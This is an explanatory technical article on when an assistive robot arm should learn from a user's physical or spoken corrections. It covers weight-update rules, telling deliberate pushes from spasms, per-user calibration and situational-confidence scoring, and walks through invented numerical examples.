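# When an assistive robot should refuse to learn from a correction

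## How a correction changes a robot, and what it means to refuse one

An assistive robot arm is a motorised arm, often mounted on a wheelchair, that helps a person with limited movement to reach, grasp and carry everyday things. The user can usually interrupt it by pushing the arm, moving a joystick, pressing a switch or speaking. An input that changes what the robot is doing is called a correction. Over the past decade, roboticists have built arms that also learn from corrections, so that a push during one delivery changes how the arm moves afterwards. This saves the user from repeating the same correction, but it also allows a tremor, a bumped joystick or a remark meant for somebody else to change the robot's lasting behaviour. A designer therefore needs a gate, which is a rule that decides whether a given correction changes what the robot has stored.

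For example, an arm on a wheelchair might carry a cup from a shelf, across a tray, to its user. Her hand movement is weak and imprecise, but she can nudge the arm with some effort, work a joystick, or speak. *VoiceGuard* (Xiao and Cossovich, 2026) presents a prototype for almost exactly this job, and its account of the setting explains why none of these channels is good. A joystick drives such an arm one axis and one mode at a time. The arm moves toward the user's body, and she often cannot physically intervene. The microphone picks up caregivers (the relatives, paid carers and clinicians who also instruct the robot) as easily as it picks up her. Some users have no reliable hand movement and control a robot through biosignals, such as the electrical activity of their muscles. *Human-Centered Shared Autonomy for Motor Planning, Learning, and Control Applications* (Farhadi, Rabiee and colleagues,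 2025) describes these signals as noisy, low in bandwidth, and variable both between people and within one person.

### What the robot stores

A learning arm of the kind considered here does not memorise a path. It stores an objective, which it uses to choose among paths. The objective has two ingredients. A feature, written Φ, is a measurable aspect of a motion, such as the cup's height above the table. A weight, written θ, is the number that says how much that feature counts. The cost of a path is the sum of its features, each multiplied by its weight:

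cost(path) = θ·Φ(path) = θ₁Φ₁ + θ₂Φ₂ + …

The robot's planner searches for the path with the lowest cost. In most of this work, the designer chooses the features in advance, and learning changes only the weights.

The robot's hypothesis space is the set of all objectives it can represent in this way. An arm with one feature for height and one for effort can represent a strong or weak dislike of carrying the cup high, but no choice of weights will make it keep the cup upright, because it has no feature for tilt. If the user is trying to correct the tilt, the objective she wants is outside the hypothesis space. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, call this misspecification.

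The advantage of storing weights instead of paths is that a robot can apply what it learns from one correction to other situations, but it spreads mistaken lessons in the same way. *Physical Interaction as Communication* (Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a person who pushes the robot closer to one table, after which the robot moves closer to a second table without further help.

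### The update rule

In *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction* (Conference on Robot Learning, 2017), Bajcsy, O'Malley and colleagues showed how a robot could change its weights in the middle of a task. In their example, a robot carries a mug so high above a table that the mug would break if it slipped, and a person pushes the robot's hand down. Bajcsy and colleagues treated the push as evidence about the objective, whereas most controllers of the time treated such a push as a disturbance.

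The robot feels only a force at one moment, which is not yet a path. So it spreads the push smoothly along its planned path, keeping the start and end where they were, and takes the result as the path the person wanted. It then measures the features of both. Write Φ_R for the features of the path the robot planned and Φ_D for those of the corrected path. In the cost form that Bobu and colleagues use, the new weights are

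θ' = θ − α(Φ_D − Φ_R)

where α is a positive number that sets the size of the step. If the correction lowers a feature, the difference is negative and the weight on that feature goes up, so the robot will avoid it more in future. (Bajcsy and colleagues wrote the objective as a reward to maximise, which turns the minus sign into a plus.) The robot replans with the new weights and carries on.

The rule follows from two assumptions. One is that people tend to produce corrected paths that are cheap under their own weights. After some approximation, the probability of a correction, given weights θ', is proportional to exp(−θ'·(Φ_D − Φ_R)), apart from a term for the person's effort that does not involve the weights. The other is that the true weights probably lie near the current ones, with a bell-shaped spread of variance α. Taking logarithms and adding, the best new weights are those that maximise

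−θ'·(Φ_D − Φ_R) − ‖θ' − θ‖² / 2α

and setting the derivative to zero gives the update. The step size α thus has a meaning: it is large when the designer thinks the robot's starting weights may be far from right.

Some invented numbers show the rule at work. Suppose the cup's average height over the tray is h metres, and the easiest motion for the arm runs at 0.50 m. Let the effort feature be (h − 0.50)², with its weight fixed at 1, and let the height weight start at 0.20. The cost is 0.20h + (h − 0.50)², which is lowest at h = 0.40. The robot therefore plans to carry the cup 40 cm above the tray. The user pushes it down to 30 cm. With α = 1, the new height weight is

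0.20 − 1 × (0.30 − 0.40) = 0.30

and the cheapest path now runs at 35 cm. The robot has moved halfway to what she showed it. If she pushes down to 30 cm again, the weight rises to 0.35 and the plan drops to 32.5 cm.

Suppose instead that her hand jerks and knocks the arm up from 40 cm to 46 cm. The same arithmetic gives a weight of 0.14 and a planned height of 43 cm. The rule treats the jerk and the push alike because it includes the size and direction of the change in features but no term for the chance that the change was an accident. Losey and colleagues state explicitly that they assume interactions are meaningful. They note that a designer who regarded every push as random noise would give all pushes the same probability whatever the weights, so the weights would never change. Bobu and colleagues point out a further assumption, that some setting of the robot's weights can explain whatever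 the person did.

This hardly mattered in the study that Bajcsy and colleagues ran. Ten people worked with a seven-jointed arm that began each task with a wrong objective, which made it tilt a cup, carry it too high or pass it over a laptop. One version of the arm learned from pushes, and the other gave way to them and then returned to its plan. People applied less force, for less time, to the learning arm, and its motion came closer to the target. On a seven-point scale where a high score meant little need for correcting, the learning arm averaged 5.10 and the other arm 1.25. But the participants were 18 to 34 years old, all had technical backgrounds, and the experimenters had shown them the desired path beforehand, so their pushes were about as deliberate and well informed as pushes can be. The study is good evidence for learning from meaningful corrections, but it doesn't show what happens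 when corrections are not meaningful.

Losey (2023) later found, in *StROL*, that noisy or suboptimal input can make this kind of learning unstable, and proposed modified rules that settle on the right weights under a wider range of inputs. A gate acts earlier, by determining whether the rule should run at all, so a designer could use both a gate and a modified rule.

### Complying now and remembering later

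The update rule runs together two decisions that a designer can make separately: what the arm does now, and what it keeps.

Robots could respond to a push long before they could learn from one. Under impedance control, a standard method for arms that touch people, the arm behaves as if a spring and a damper tied it to its planned path. It gives when somebody pushes it and returns to the path when they let go, and the weights don't change. Another method deforms the rest of the planned path in the direction of the push, also without changing the weights. Temporary compliance means following a correction now, within safety limits, without storing it. For the user with the cup, deforming the path is probably better, because one nudge keeps the cup low until it reaches her, whereas under impedance control she would have to hold it down the whole way.

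So a robot can refuse to learn from a correction without resisting the person. Bobu and colleagues suggest that an assistive robot might simply dismiss a correction it cannot explain and carry on with its task. That seems sensible as a rule for what the robot learns, but if it also governs how the robot moves, it could leave a weak user struggling against the arm. Their own system avoids the worst of this because it follows its path under impedance control, so the arm still yields to the person's hand when the weights don't change.

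A robot can have good reason to comply with a correction without learning from it, even when the user plainly meant it. She may have pushed the cup down because a visitor was leaning over the tray. *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* (Wang, 2026), a study of 876 corrections from 120 people, treats a correction as showing only that the person preferred the new motion to the one it replaced. The new motion may be an acceptable response to an immediate problem but still differ from what the person would ideally want.

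A robot can also keep a correction for a shorter or longer time. Bajcsy and colleagues changed the weights for the rest of the current task, and wrote that how and when to carry them over to new tasks "remains open". Someone has to decide whether tonight's push should still apply at breakfast tomorrow. Drawing engineering lessons from a three-year robotics consortium, Khalastchi's *When "No Worries" Went Wrong* (2026) argues that permission to write to a robot's persistent memory should be decided separately from permission to act. One of the consortium's robots asked for confirmation before it changed a stored record that conflicted with what a person had just told it. *Who Taught the Robot That?* (2026) shows why this matters by describing a log of every session's corrections and updates. Replaying the logged updates in order, starting from the original policy, exactly reproduces the robot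 in use.

The arm obeys every stop command without passing it through the gate, no matter who gives it or how unclear the reason is. Xiao and Cossovich built their prototype so that "stop" bypasses the language model and the network and goes straight to the arm's controller. In tests run by lab members, the command halted the arm in all 20 trials, with a median delay of 210 milliseconds. A study with wheelchair users was still under ethics review. A stop contains no corrected path, so the robot has no Φ_D to compare with its plan and should not invent one.

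### Four outcomes and two errors

With compliance settled separately, the gate has four possible outcomes for the robot's memory. It can learn, applying the full update. It can learn a little, applying a fraction of it. It can hold the correction, keeping it pending until more evidence or a confirmation arrives. Or it can refuse, and discard it. One extra factor, g, covers most of this:

θ' = θ − gα(Φ_D − Φ_R)

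Here g is 1 if the robot learns from the correction, 0 if it refuses, and in between if it learns a little. Bobu and colleagues derive an update of this form, in which g reflects the probability that the robot's features can explain the correction. A robot that holds a correction leaves g undecided and saves the feature difference for later.

The table shows each outcome for the user's push from 40 cm to 30 cm. It uses the same invented numbers as before, with g = 0.25 for learning a little. In every row, the arm moves down to 30 cm when she pushes it.

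| Outcome | Height weight afterwards | Height of the next planned delivery | What happens to the correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learn | 0.30 | 35 cm | Fully applied |
| Learn a little | 0.225 | about 39 cm | Partly applied |
| Hold | 0.20 | 40 cm | Kept pending |
| Refuse | 0.20 | 40 cm | Discarded |

A gate can make two kinds of error. A false acceptance is learning from a correction the robot should have refused, and a false rejection is refusing one it should have learned from. For the user, a correction that the robot holds for later but never returns to is also a false rejection.

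Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Yield*, give the two errors separate penalties and have a simulated household robot choose between accepting a correction, rejecting it, checking the facts and asking the speaker. Their corrections are claims about where an object is, which the robot can check by opening a cupboard. A preference about the height of a cup is harder to check, because often the robot can only ask the user or watch what she does next.

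Both errors do more harm when the user has trouble correcting the robot again. For example, to undo the jerk that raised the planned height from 40 cm to 43 cm, she must push the arm back down to 40 cm. Each push moves the plan only halfway, so she needs two good pushes to bring it within a centimetre of where it was. If only half her attempts come out as she intends, two good pushes take four attempts on average, and a robot that learns from everything will also learn from the bad ones. Losey and colleagues saw a milder version of this in simulation. A simulated person who tended to pull the cup toward their own body by accident had to correct the robot on 5.24 timesteps on average when the robot updated all its weights at once, compared with 3.56 when it updated only the weight whose feature had changed most. The difference came largely from undoing what Losey and colleagues call unintended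 learning, in which the robot changes a weight that the person did not mean to change.

False rejection is less dramatic, but it recurs. If the user drinks six times a day and the robot keeps refusing a correction that she means, she makes the same tiring push 42 times a week. *A Few Words Go a Long Way* (2026) criticizes much earlier work for a similar problem, in which the robot uses a correction once and then effectively discards it, so people must correct similar failures in later sessions. It proposes a permanent library of skills written from people's spoken corrections. But storage can make mistakes last too. Khalastchi reports that when the consortium's robots stored their interpretations of spoken requests to save time, a wrong interpretation could become a persistent error. A user who can easily push again will tolerate a good deal of either failure. Because the user in this example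 can't easily do that, a gate that refuses whenever it is in doubt would not serve her much better than one that never refuses.

### The order of the checks

A designer can build the gate as a sequence of questions about each correction:

1. Did the person mean to correct the robot at all?
2. Can any objective in the hypothesis space explain the correction? An estimate called situational confidence, written β, measures how well.
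3. If not, do many unexplained corrections together point to a concept that the robot lacks?
4. Would learning it weaken a protected constraint, meaning a safety limit that corrections may not relax?
5. Is the meaning clear enough to act on, or should the robot hold the correction and ask?
6. Has another person, such as a caregiver, asked for the opposite?

The order of the checks matters somewhat. A robot that skipped the first question would count tremors as evidence of a missing concept, and one that asked for confirmation before checking its safety limits could ask the user to approve a change that it must then refuse. The designer also has to decide how the robot tells the user about a refusal, how she can teach it the missing feature, what threshold to set for each check, and how to undo lessons the robot learns by mistake.

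## Deciding whether the input was a deliberate correction

Many things other than a correction can put force on an assistive arm or move its controls. A spasm can shove the arm, a tremor can shake the joystick, and a user who leans over to see her tray can rest her weight on the gripper. A sip-and-puff switch, which turns breaths through a straw into commands, can register a breath that was too hard or too late. If the arm bumps into the table, its joint sensors will measure a force much like a push from a person.

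Some of these events will be common among the people who need such an arm. After a spinal cord injury at neck level, 78% to 93% of people have symptoms of spasticity and 36% to 52% find it a problem, according to *Characterization of Involuntary Contractions after Spinal Cord Injury*. Doctors classically define spasticity as resistance to stretching that increases with the speed of the stretch, but patients mostly describe muscles that contract by themselves. A review, *Percutaneous Cryoneurolysis for Upper Limb Spasticity*, puts its prevalence at 60% to 90% in multiple sclerosis and 20% to 40% after a stroke. These are rates of symptoms, but how often a spasm reaches the robot will depend on where the arm sits and what triggers the spasm.

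An input can also be voluntary without being a correction. *WAFFLE* (2025) describes a feeding robot that uses wearable sensors to judge when to bring a bite forward. People accidentally stopped the robot by opening their mouths in anticipation as the food came near. The researchers changed the robot so that it finished the movement once it was within 5 centimetres of the mouth, then tried it with two people with motor impairments. The fix relies on context, because someone whose mouth is open that close to the food is most likely getting ready to eat. A designer could write similar rules for the cup. For example, a user who leans into the arm as the cup arrives is probably just trying to drink.

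### From intended action to measured command

*Customized Handling of Unintended Interface Operation in Assistive Robots* (Gopinath, Nejati Javaremi and Argall, 2020) models how a command can go wrong on its way from the person to the robot. The user intends an action a, such as lowering the cup, and means to produce it with a physical command c, such as a soft puff. The interface then measures a command m, which may be a hard puff. She may have forgotten which puff lowers the cup, or she may have puffed harder than she meant to. The model represents the first kind of slip with a probability table p(c | a) and the second with p(m | c), which covers the effects of both her body and the device on the command.

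The robot sees only m, so it reasons backwards with Bayes' rule:

p(a | m) ∝ p(a) × Σ p(m | c) p(c | a)

The sum is over every command she might have intended, and p(a) is the probability of the action before any input arrived, given what the robot knows about the task.

An example with invented numbers shows the effect. Suppose a soft puff lowers the cup and a hard puff switches the arm to another mode. The user never confuses the two commands, but a quarter of her intended soft puffs come out hard, and a tenth of her intended hard puffs come out soft. The robot measures a hard puff when it had estimated that she was nine times as likely to want the cup lowered as to want a mode switch. Lowering scores 0.9 × 0.25 = 0.225 and switching scores 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, so the robot estimates the chance that she wanted to lower the cup as 0.225 / (0.225 + 0.09), or about 71%.

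That may not be enough to overrule her. Under the algorithm, the robot steps in only if its best guess differs from the measured command and the entropy of its guesses is below a threshold. Entropy measures how uncertain the guesses are, and a coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit. The entropy in the example is 0.86 bits, so with a threshold of 0.5 bits the robot would carry out the hard puff as measured. If it had thought lowering 49 times as likely to begin with, it would be 93% sure she meant lowering, the entropy would be 0.36 bits, and it would step in.

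The robot can block the command, so that nothing happens, or replace it with the command it infers the user meant. Gopinath and colleagues compared the two methods in simulation, using paths with one to three turns and noise from 0.1 to 0.7 in each table, where 0 is perfect and 1 is random. Replacing commands worked best, followed by blocking them, then giving no help. The differences shrank as the simulated user became more confused about which command did what.

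They then had ten people steer a simulated point robot with a sip-and-puff switch, for 360 trials of up to 50 seconds. Replacing commands again worked best, with people finishing fastest, succeeding more often and reporting less workload. But blocking commands was slower than no help, because a person whose command was blocked had to stop and work out the right one, whereas a person without help could undo a wrong mode switch by quickly making two more. Successful trials took the minimum of five mode switches with either kind of help, and up to three times as many without it. *Interface-Aware Assistance for 7-DoF Robot Arm Teleoperation* (Nejati Javaremi, Loke and Argall, 2024) later applied the approach to a real seven-jointed arm in case studies with people with spinal cord injuries.

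A gate can't use this method unchanged. In the experiment, p(a) was based on a path fixed in advance, and the system knew the best sequence of commands, so an unlikely command was usually a slip. But a user makes a correction when she thinks the robot is wrong about the task. If the robot computes p(a) from its current objective, it will assign every real correction a low probability and may treat it as a slip. It would be safer to take only the table p(m | c) from the model, since it describes the user's body and her device, and to assign the possible corrections roughly equal prior probabilities.

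Replacing a correction that the robot thinks was a slip seems reasonable for movement, because the user can see a wrong replacement at once and react to it. For learning, the robot should refuse or hold such a correction, because a wrong replacement in the stored weights would record the robot's own guess as evidence about what she wants.

### Telling a push from a knock

A robot gets more information from physical contact than from four kinds of breath. *A Data-Driven Approach for Contact Detection, Classification and Reaction* (Lippi, Gillini and colleagues, 2021) describes two neural networks trained for a Kinova Jaco2, an arm with seven joints. The first uses the size of the estimated torque on the joints to label each 20-millisecond sample as contact or no contact. If there is contact, the second uses the size of the estimated force at the contact point, which a camera helps to locate,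 to label the contact as intentional or accidental. Neither uses the direction of the force.

One person supplied all the training data, including about five minutes of it for the second network. On new data from that person, the first network was right for about 94% of samples and the second for about 89%. On data from four other people, the figures were about 89% and 82%. Lippi and colleagues do not mention any participant with a disability.

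The overall accuracy doesn't show that the network was worse at recognising accidental samples than intentional ones, which matters if it decides what the robot learns from. Among the four new people, it labelled somewhere between 27% and 34% of accidental samples as intentional, and between 11% and 15% of intentional samples as accidental. (These are ranges because the published table doesn't mark which axis holds the true labels.) For illustration, if the error rates for whole contacts were the same as for single samples, the network might accept 34% of accidents and reject 11% of real corrections. At those rates, if one contact in ten were an accident, about 4% of the contacts that the robot learns from would be accidents. If half were accidents, as might happen on a day with frequent spasms, the share would be 28%.

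A gate should be able to do better than this because it has more time. Some of the errors came in the first moments of a contact, before the networks had enough data. A controller must react in those moments, but a gate can wait until the contact ends and use all the data from it. Lippi and colleagues' use of the label is also less suitable here. After an accidental contact, their robot backed away until it was about 40 centimetres from the person, which would be a nuisance in an arm bringing somebody a drink. A gate can use the label only to decide whether the robot learns from the contact.

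It is harder to know whether the networks would recognise a spasm. Their examples of accidental contact came from a person bumping into a robot, presumably in short knocks. A spasm may last for seconds, and a network whose only input is the size of a force over time could classify it as somebody guiding the arm. A weak user's deliberate push may also be short and uneven enough to resemble a bump.

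Bumps against furniture seem easier to identify. In *Multi-Class Human/Object Detection on Robot Manipulators using Proprioceptive Sensing*, Hehli, Heiniger and colleagues (2025) used only the joint sensors of a Franka Panda arm to tell what it had hit. Their classifier was right in 82 of 90 live tests with aluminium, hard plastic and a dummy human arm, including all 30 with the dummy. But no real person was involved in these tests, and the robot repeated the motions used in training. A robot that can tell it has hit a metal table frame can rule out a correction. If it has touched something soft, it still has to determine whether someone pushed it deliberately or just leaned on it, and who that was.

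### What timing adds

People usually correct a robot because of something it has just done, whereas most spasms have nothing to do with how high the cup is. The moment at which an input arrives is therefore evidence about whether it was deliberate. If force and timing are independent once the cause is known, their evidence multiplies:

odds of deliberate = prior odds × force ratio × timing ratio

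Each ratio is the probability of the observation if the input was a deliberate correction, divided by its probability if the input was an accident. For example, if the prior odds are 1 to 1 and the ratios are 2 for force and 3 for timing, the odds that the push was deliberate are 6 to 1, a probability of 86%. If the push comes at an odd moment and the timing ratio is 1/3 instead, the probability drops to 40%.

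To judge whether an input was a deliberate correction, the robot needs to know when people intervene, and they do so less consistently than most learning methods assume. In *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), 60 people watched an arm put coloured shapes into holes and corrected it by hand whenever they saw fit. When the robot's own plan would succeed three times in four, people corrected 9.8% of the motions that would have succeeded and missed 2.8% of the failures. When it would succeed one time in four, they corrected 2.0% of the good motions and missed 11.3% of the failures. They seem to have held the better robot to a higher standard. Some deliberate corrections are therefore unnecessary, and a gate that accepts an input only when it detects a mistake would reject these as accidents.

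Two 2026 studies use a larger set of data from the same experiment, with 120 people and 3,585 corrections. In *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing*, Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald (2026) trained a model on seven features of the robot's motion, such as how directly it was heading for the goal. The model was better at predicting whether and when a person would step in than one that used only the efficiency of the path. They also tried to use the first moment of the correction to infer where the person wanted the shape to go. Knowing the timing helped if the correction came in the first 90% of the motion, but including the latest corrections made the inference worse.

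Wang's study used only the 876 corrections made in the first 90% of the motion, about a quarter of the total. The rest came later. Wang assumed that the value a person places on the robot's state falls at every time step until the person intervenes. A model built on this assumption predicted the time left before a correction with an average error of about 0.94 seconds. An alternative model, in which the value rises to a peak and then falls, did somewhat worse. The results also held for people whose corrections the model had not seen.

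These numbers are good for forecasting, but a gate would use the forecast to doubt a person who has already acted. In *When, Where, and What to Correct* (2026), a model learned from the moments just before people took over from a robot inserting a marker, and it flagged 17 of 36 new interventions. A gate that treated every unpredicted input as an accident would have discarded the other 19.

The assumptions look weaker still for someone who reacts slowly. Volunteers for the 2025 experiment had to be able to stand for up to an hour. Suppose the user with the cup needs three seconds to get her hand to the arm after she decides to correct it. At 10 centimetres a second, the cup moves 30 centimetres in that time. The robot may treat the push as a correction to the cup's current position, or find nothing wrong there and dismiss it. Wang's method compares states a tenth of a second apart, so a three-second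 delay would produce 30 comparisons from after her decision. If the robot's motion was improving by then, all 30 would rank the worse state above the better one.

A designer can allow for the delay by fitting it to the user. If d is the delay, the probability of a correction at time t becomes

P(correction at t) = Σ P(d) × P(decision at t − d)

which spreads the blame over the earlier part of the motion. If her delay varies a lot, it spreads so widely that timing says little.

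In people with spasticity, a fast stretch can trigger a reflex, so a robot arm that moves the user's hand abruptly may itself cause a spasm right after the movement. Until the robot has good data on a particular user, it would be sensible to count timing only modestly as evidence that an input was deliberate, and never as evidence that it wasn't.

### Making the update tolerate noise

Instead of screening inputs, a designer can modify the update rule, as in *StROL*, which *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (2026) lists among the current methods for learning from corrections. In *StROL*, Mehta, Losey and colleagues treat the robot's weights as a system that should settle on the person's true weights, θ*. Let s be the change that the ordinary rule proposes and k an extra term, so that the new weights are θ + α(s + k). Learning moves closer to the truth whenever

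α²‖s + k‖² < 2α(θ* − θ)·(s + k)

With a single weight, this means the step must go in the right direction and be less than twice the remaining error. In the earlier cup example, the user wants the cup at 30 centimetres, which needs a height weight of 0.40, and the robot's weight starts at 0.20. Her push gives a step of +0.10, which passes. The jerk gives a step of −0.06, which fails because it goes the wrong way.

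The robot doesn't know θ*, so it can't check the condition during use, and a neural network learns k beforehand from simulated people. The designer supplies a list of likely preferences and a model of human error, and the network learns to meet the condition for as many simulated inputs as possible. The size of k can't exceed that of s, so that k doesn't outweigh what the person does.

In simulations with a robot arm, the network trained on random errors with a spread of 25% of the largest possible action. It beat the ordinary rule and two modified ones, even when the simulated people were noisier than in training. When the simulated people's preferences came from outside the designer's list, the network did no better than the other rules. Twelve people, with an average age of 23.5, then taught a real arm three ways to carry a cup. They spent less time correcting the arm when it used the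 network than when it used the two modified rules, and the arm ended up closer to what they had been asked to teach.

The best argument for this approach over a gate is that a robot that ignores inputs it can't explain may learn nothing from a person whose inputs are very noisy. The drawback of this approach is that k pulls the robot toward preferences the designer expected. Mehta and colleagues warn that too strong a pull would stop people from teaching the robot anything else, and a disabled user may well want something the designer didn't think of.

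The error model also matters because a user's errors may not average out to zero, as *StROL*'s training errors did. Spasticity in the arm tends to bend the elbow and pull the limb in toward the body. If the user's accidents mostly pull the cup toward her, more data will not cancel them out. The method allows for a constant bias in the error model, so a designer who had measured the user's bias could include it.

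### Calibrating the check to one user

All of these methods need numbers that describe one person's deliberate and accidental inputs. A calibration session could collect them in the following steps. Gopinath and colleagues used the first step, and the others are suggestions for addressing the problems above.

1. **Prompted commands.** A screen asks for one input at a time, such as a soft puff or a push downward, and the robot records what arrives. This gives p(m | c). In separate trials the screen shows an action and the user picks the command, which gives p(c | a).
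2. **Rest.** The user keeps her hand on the arm or the straw in her mouth while the robot carries an empty cup along a path that she is happy with. Whatever the robot records is unintended, and shows how often accidents happen, how strong they are and which way they go.
3. **Planned mistakes.** The robot does something she has agreed to correct, such as lifting the cup much too high. The time before she responds gives her delay.
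4. **Setting the check.** The designer compares her own deliberate and unintended inputs and chooses the measure that best separates them.
5. **Repeats.** She does a short version again at other times of day and whenever the interface changes.

The published step needs changing for some users. Gopinath and colleagues gave people five seconds per trial and had them repeat the training until they reached a minimum level of skill. A person who needs six seconds would fail every trial. Fatigue also limits how many prompted pushes a user can make, so the estimated error rate will be imprecise. If 5 of 20 pushes go wrong, the estimate is 25%, with a standard error of about 10 percentage points.

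Skipping the calibration would probably be worse. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that able-bodied testers push with 12 newtons on average, with a standard deviation of 3, and that the designer ignores anything below 6 newtons as noise. This discards about 2% of the testers' pushes. The user's deliberate pushes average 5 newtons with a standard deviation of 2, so it discards 69% of hers. Her spasms reach 15 newtons and all get through. The filter now does nearly the opposite of its job. Lowering the limit to 2 newtons would keep 93% of her pushes, but it would do nothing about the spasms, so the designer has to look at direction or duration as well. (A weak push that survives this check can still cause trouble at the next one, because it can lower the robot's situational confidence.)

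Some evidence suggests that data from able-bodied people are a poor guide. In *Characterization of Assistive Robot Arm Teleoperation*, Nejati Javaremi and Argall (2020) found that people with and without spinal cord injuries differed in how they used a robot arm and how hard they found the tasks, and that the type of interface also affected the results. They point out that the help a person needs can change within a day because of pain or fatigue, and over longer periods with rehabilitation, illness or age.

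A check that fits the user in the morning may refuse her real corrections by evening. The robot can watch for this by tracking whether the pushes it refuses are repeated. If a similar push follows a few seconds later and again at the next delivery, the pushes are probably not accidental, and the robot should stop relying on the old calibration and offer her a new one. This does not apply if her resting data show accidents that repeat in the same way.

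## Testing one correction against the features the robot knows

A user can push the arm on purpose and still teach it the wrong thing. Suppose the arm brings the cup too close to her face and she pushes it away. The robot has a feature for the cup's height above the tray but none for its distance from her. Her push also happens to lower the cup by a few centimetres, so the update rule raises the weight on height, and from then on the arm carries the cup lower but just as close to her.

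Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018) start from a similar case in *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* and propose a test based on effort. Someone who only wanted the cup lower would have pushed it down. If the person pushed mostly sideways, most of the effort went into something the robot has no feature for. They write that the person probably meant to correct something else, or "possibly nothing at all". In 2020 Bobu and colleagues published a fuller version of the method that also covers demonstrations, in which a person guides the arm through a whole task.

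### Scoring a push by its wasted effort

The method keeps the ordinary update rule's assumption that people tend to choose corrections that are cheap under their own weights, which roboticists call a noisily rational model. For a person with weights θ, the probability of a push u is

P(u | θ, β) ∝ exp(−β(θ·Φ_D + λ‖u‖²))

Here u is the list of torques that the push puts on the arm's joints, and ‖u‖², the sum of their squares, measures her effort. Φ_D again stands for the features of the corrected path, and λ is a positive number that sets how much effort counts. β sets how strictly the person minimises this cost. At β = 0 every push is equally likely, and as β grows the probability concentrates around the lowest-cost push.

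Most methods fix β in advance, but Bobu and colleagues estimate it from the input, and this estimate is the robot's situational confidence. A large β fits well if some setting of the weights makes the push look sensible, but only a small β fits if the push looks wasteful under every setting.

Ideally, the robot would weigh up every combination of θ and β. For demonstrations Bobu and colleagues do roughly that after the event, with 19 settings of three weights and nine values of β between 0.01 and 100. A push needs a quicker answer because the arm is still moving. So they assume that the person first chooses the feature values she wants and then picks a push that produces them. All pushes that produce the same feature values have the same θ·Φ_D, so the weights cancel and only effort is left. The robot can then score a push in three steps:

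1. It deforms its planned path in the direction of the push and measures the features of the result, Φ_D.
2. It searches for u*, the push with the least effort that would have produced the same Φ_D.
3. It compares the effort of the two pushes.

After an approximation, the logarithm of the probability of the actual push is, apart from a constant,

−βλ(‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²) + (k/2) log β

where k is the number of torques in u, which is 7 for an arm with seven joints. The first term counts against a large β if she wasted effort. The second counts in favour of a large β, because a stricter model concentrates its probability on fewer pushes. Setting the derivative to zero finds the balance between them:

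β̂ = k / (2λ(‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²))

The hat on β̂ marks an estimate. As an invented example, suppose λ = 1 and the user's push has a squared effort of 10. If the lowest-effort push with the same effect on height has a squared effort of 9.5, then β̂ = 7 / (2 × 0.5) = 7. If that push has a squared effort of only 3, then β̂ = 7 / (2 × 7) = 0.5.

For a small push and a single feature, the formula has a simple geometric meaning. The cheapest push u* is the part of u that points in the most efficient direction for changing the feature, and the wasted effort is ‖u‖² sin²φ, where φ is the angle between u and that direction. The push that scored 7 was about 13 degrees off, and the one that scored 0.5 was about 57 degrees off. (These are angles between sets of joint torques, so they only roughly match what an onlooker would see.)

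A poor search for u* can make the score wrong. Bobu and colleagues found that their solver could return a bad answer if it started in the wrong place, and that starting from no push worked reasonably well. If the search started at the user's own push and stayed there, the wasted effort would be zero and β̂ would be infinite, so the features the robot knows would appear to explain any push.

The other is the number of features. Each one adds a condition that u* has to meet, which leaves less room for an alternative that takes less effort. With seven independent features and seven joints, a small push usually has no alternative, so again the features seem to explain every correction. Bobu and colleagues avoid this by computing β̂ separately for each feature. They say they do this because people tend to change several features by accident, but it also keeps the test useful as the robot's list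 of features grows.

### From the score to the weights

Doubling λ would halve every score, so the robot can interpret a score only by comparing it with scores from pushes whose purpose is known. Bobu and colleagues told people what to correct, recorded their pushes, and computed β̂ for each one. They then fitted one chi-squared distribution, a lopsided curve over positive numbers, to the scores of explained pushes and another to the scores of unexplained ones. For each new push, the robot calculates how likely its score is under each curve, then uses Bayes' rule to compute the probability that the push is explained, treating the two cases as equally likely beforehand.

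To continue the example, suppose that explained scores follow a chi-squared distribution with five degrees of freedom and unexplained scores one with a single degree of freedom. (These curves are invented.) The ratio between them works out at β̂²/3, so that

odds that the robot's features explain the push = β̂² / 3

A score of 7 gives odds of about 16 to 1, or a probability of 94%. A score of 0.5 gives odds of 1 to 12, or 8%.

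This probability, p, then scales down the update. In terms of the factor g introduced earlier, the new weights are θ' = θ − gα(Φ_D − Φ_R), and for a robot with one feature

g = pA / (pA + (1 − p)B)

A = exp(−θ'(Φ_D − Φ_R))

B = √(ν/π) · exp(−ν(Φ_D − Φ_R)²)

A measures how well the change in the feature fits the new weight. B measures how well the change fits random noise around the robot's planned path, and ν sets how narrow that noise is. If p is 1, g is 1 and the robot makes the ordinary update, but if p is 0, the robot learns nothing. Because θ' appears on both sides of the equation, the robot has to solve it numerically.

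Before the user pushes the cup from 40 cm to 30 cm, her height weight is 0.20. α is 1, and setting ν to π keeps both A and B close to 1, so g stays close to p. The push moves the cup by the same amount during this delivery whatever its score, but a higher score changes the plan for the next delivery more. If the push was well aimed and scored 7, g is 0.95, the weight rises to about 0.295 and the next planned height is 35.3 cm, close to the 35 cm that a full update would give. If the push scored 0.5, g is 0.08, the weight rises only to 0.208 and the next planned height is 39.6 cm.

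Bobu and colleagues warn that the robot will learn from every correction if the noise setting ν is too high or too low. With ν at 1,000, the push that scored 0.5 would get 99% of the full update, although the probability that the robot's features explain it is still only 8%. The noise model is then so narrow that it would almost never produce a 10 cm change, so the robot treats the change as intentional. Bobu and colleagues suggest checking ν on the recorded pushes, and list the lack of an automatic way to set it as a limitation. A designer could also drop A and B and use p as the factor g, which loses some of the theory but removes a setting that can disable the gate without warning.

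### Experiments with pushes

Bobu and colleagues first checked whether β̂ separates the two kinds of push. Twelve people each pushed a seven-jointed Jaco arm while it carried a cup along a fixed path. The researchers asked them to change the cup's distance from the table, its distance from the person, or its tilt, and to push only once per run. The robot did not learn during these runs. Afterwards, the researchers computed what β̂ would have been if the robot had known only some of the features, so the same push could count as an explained correction in one analysis and an unexplained one in another.

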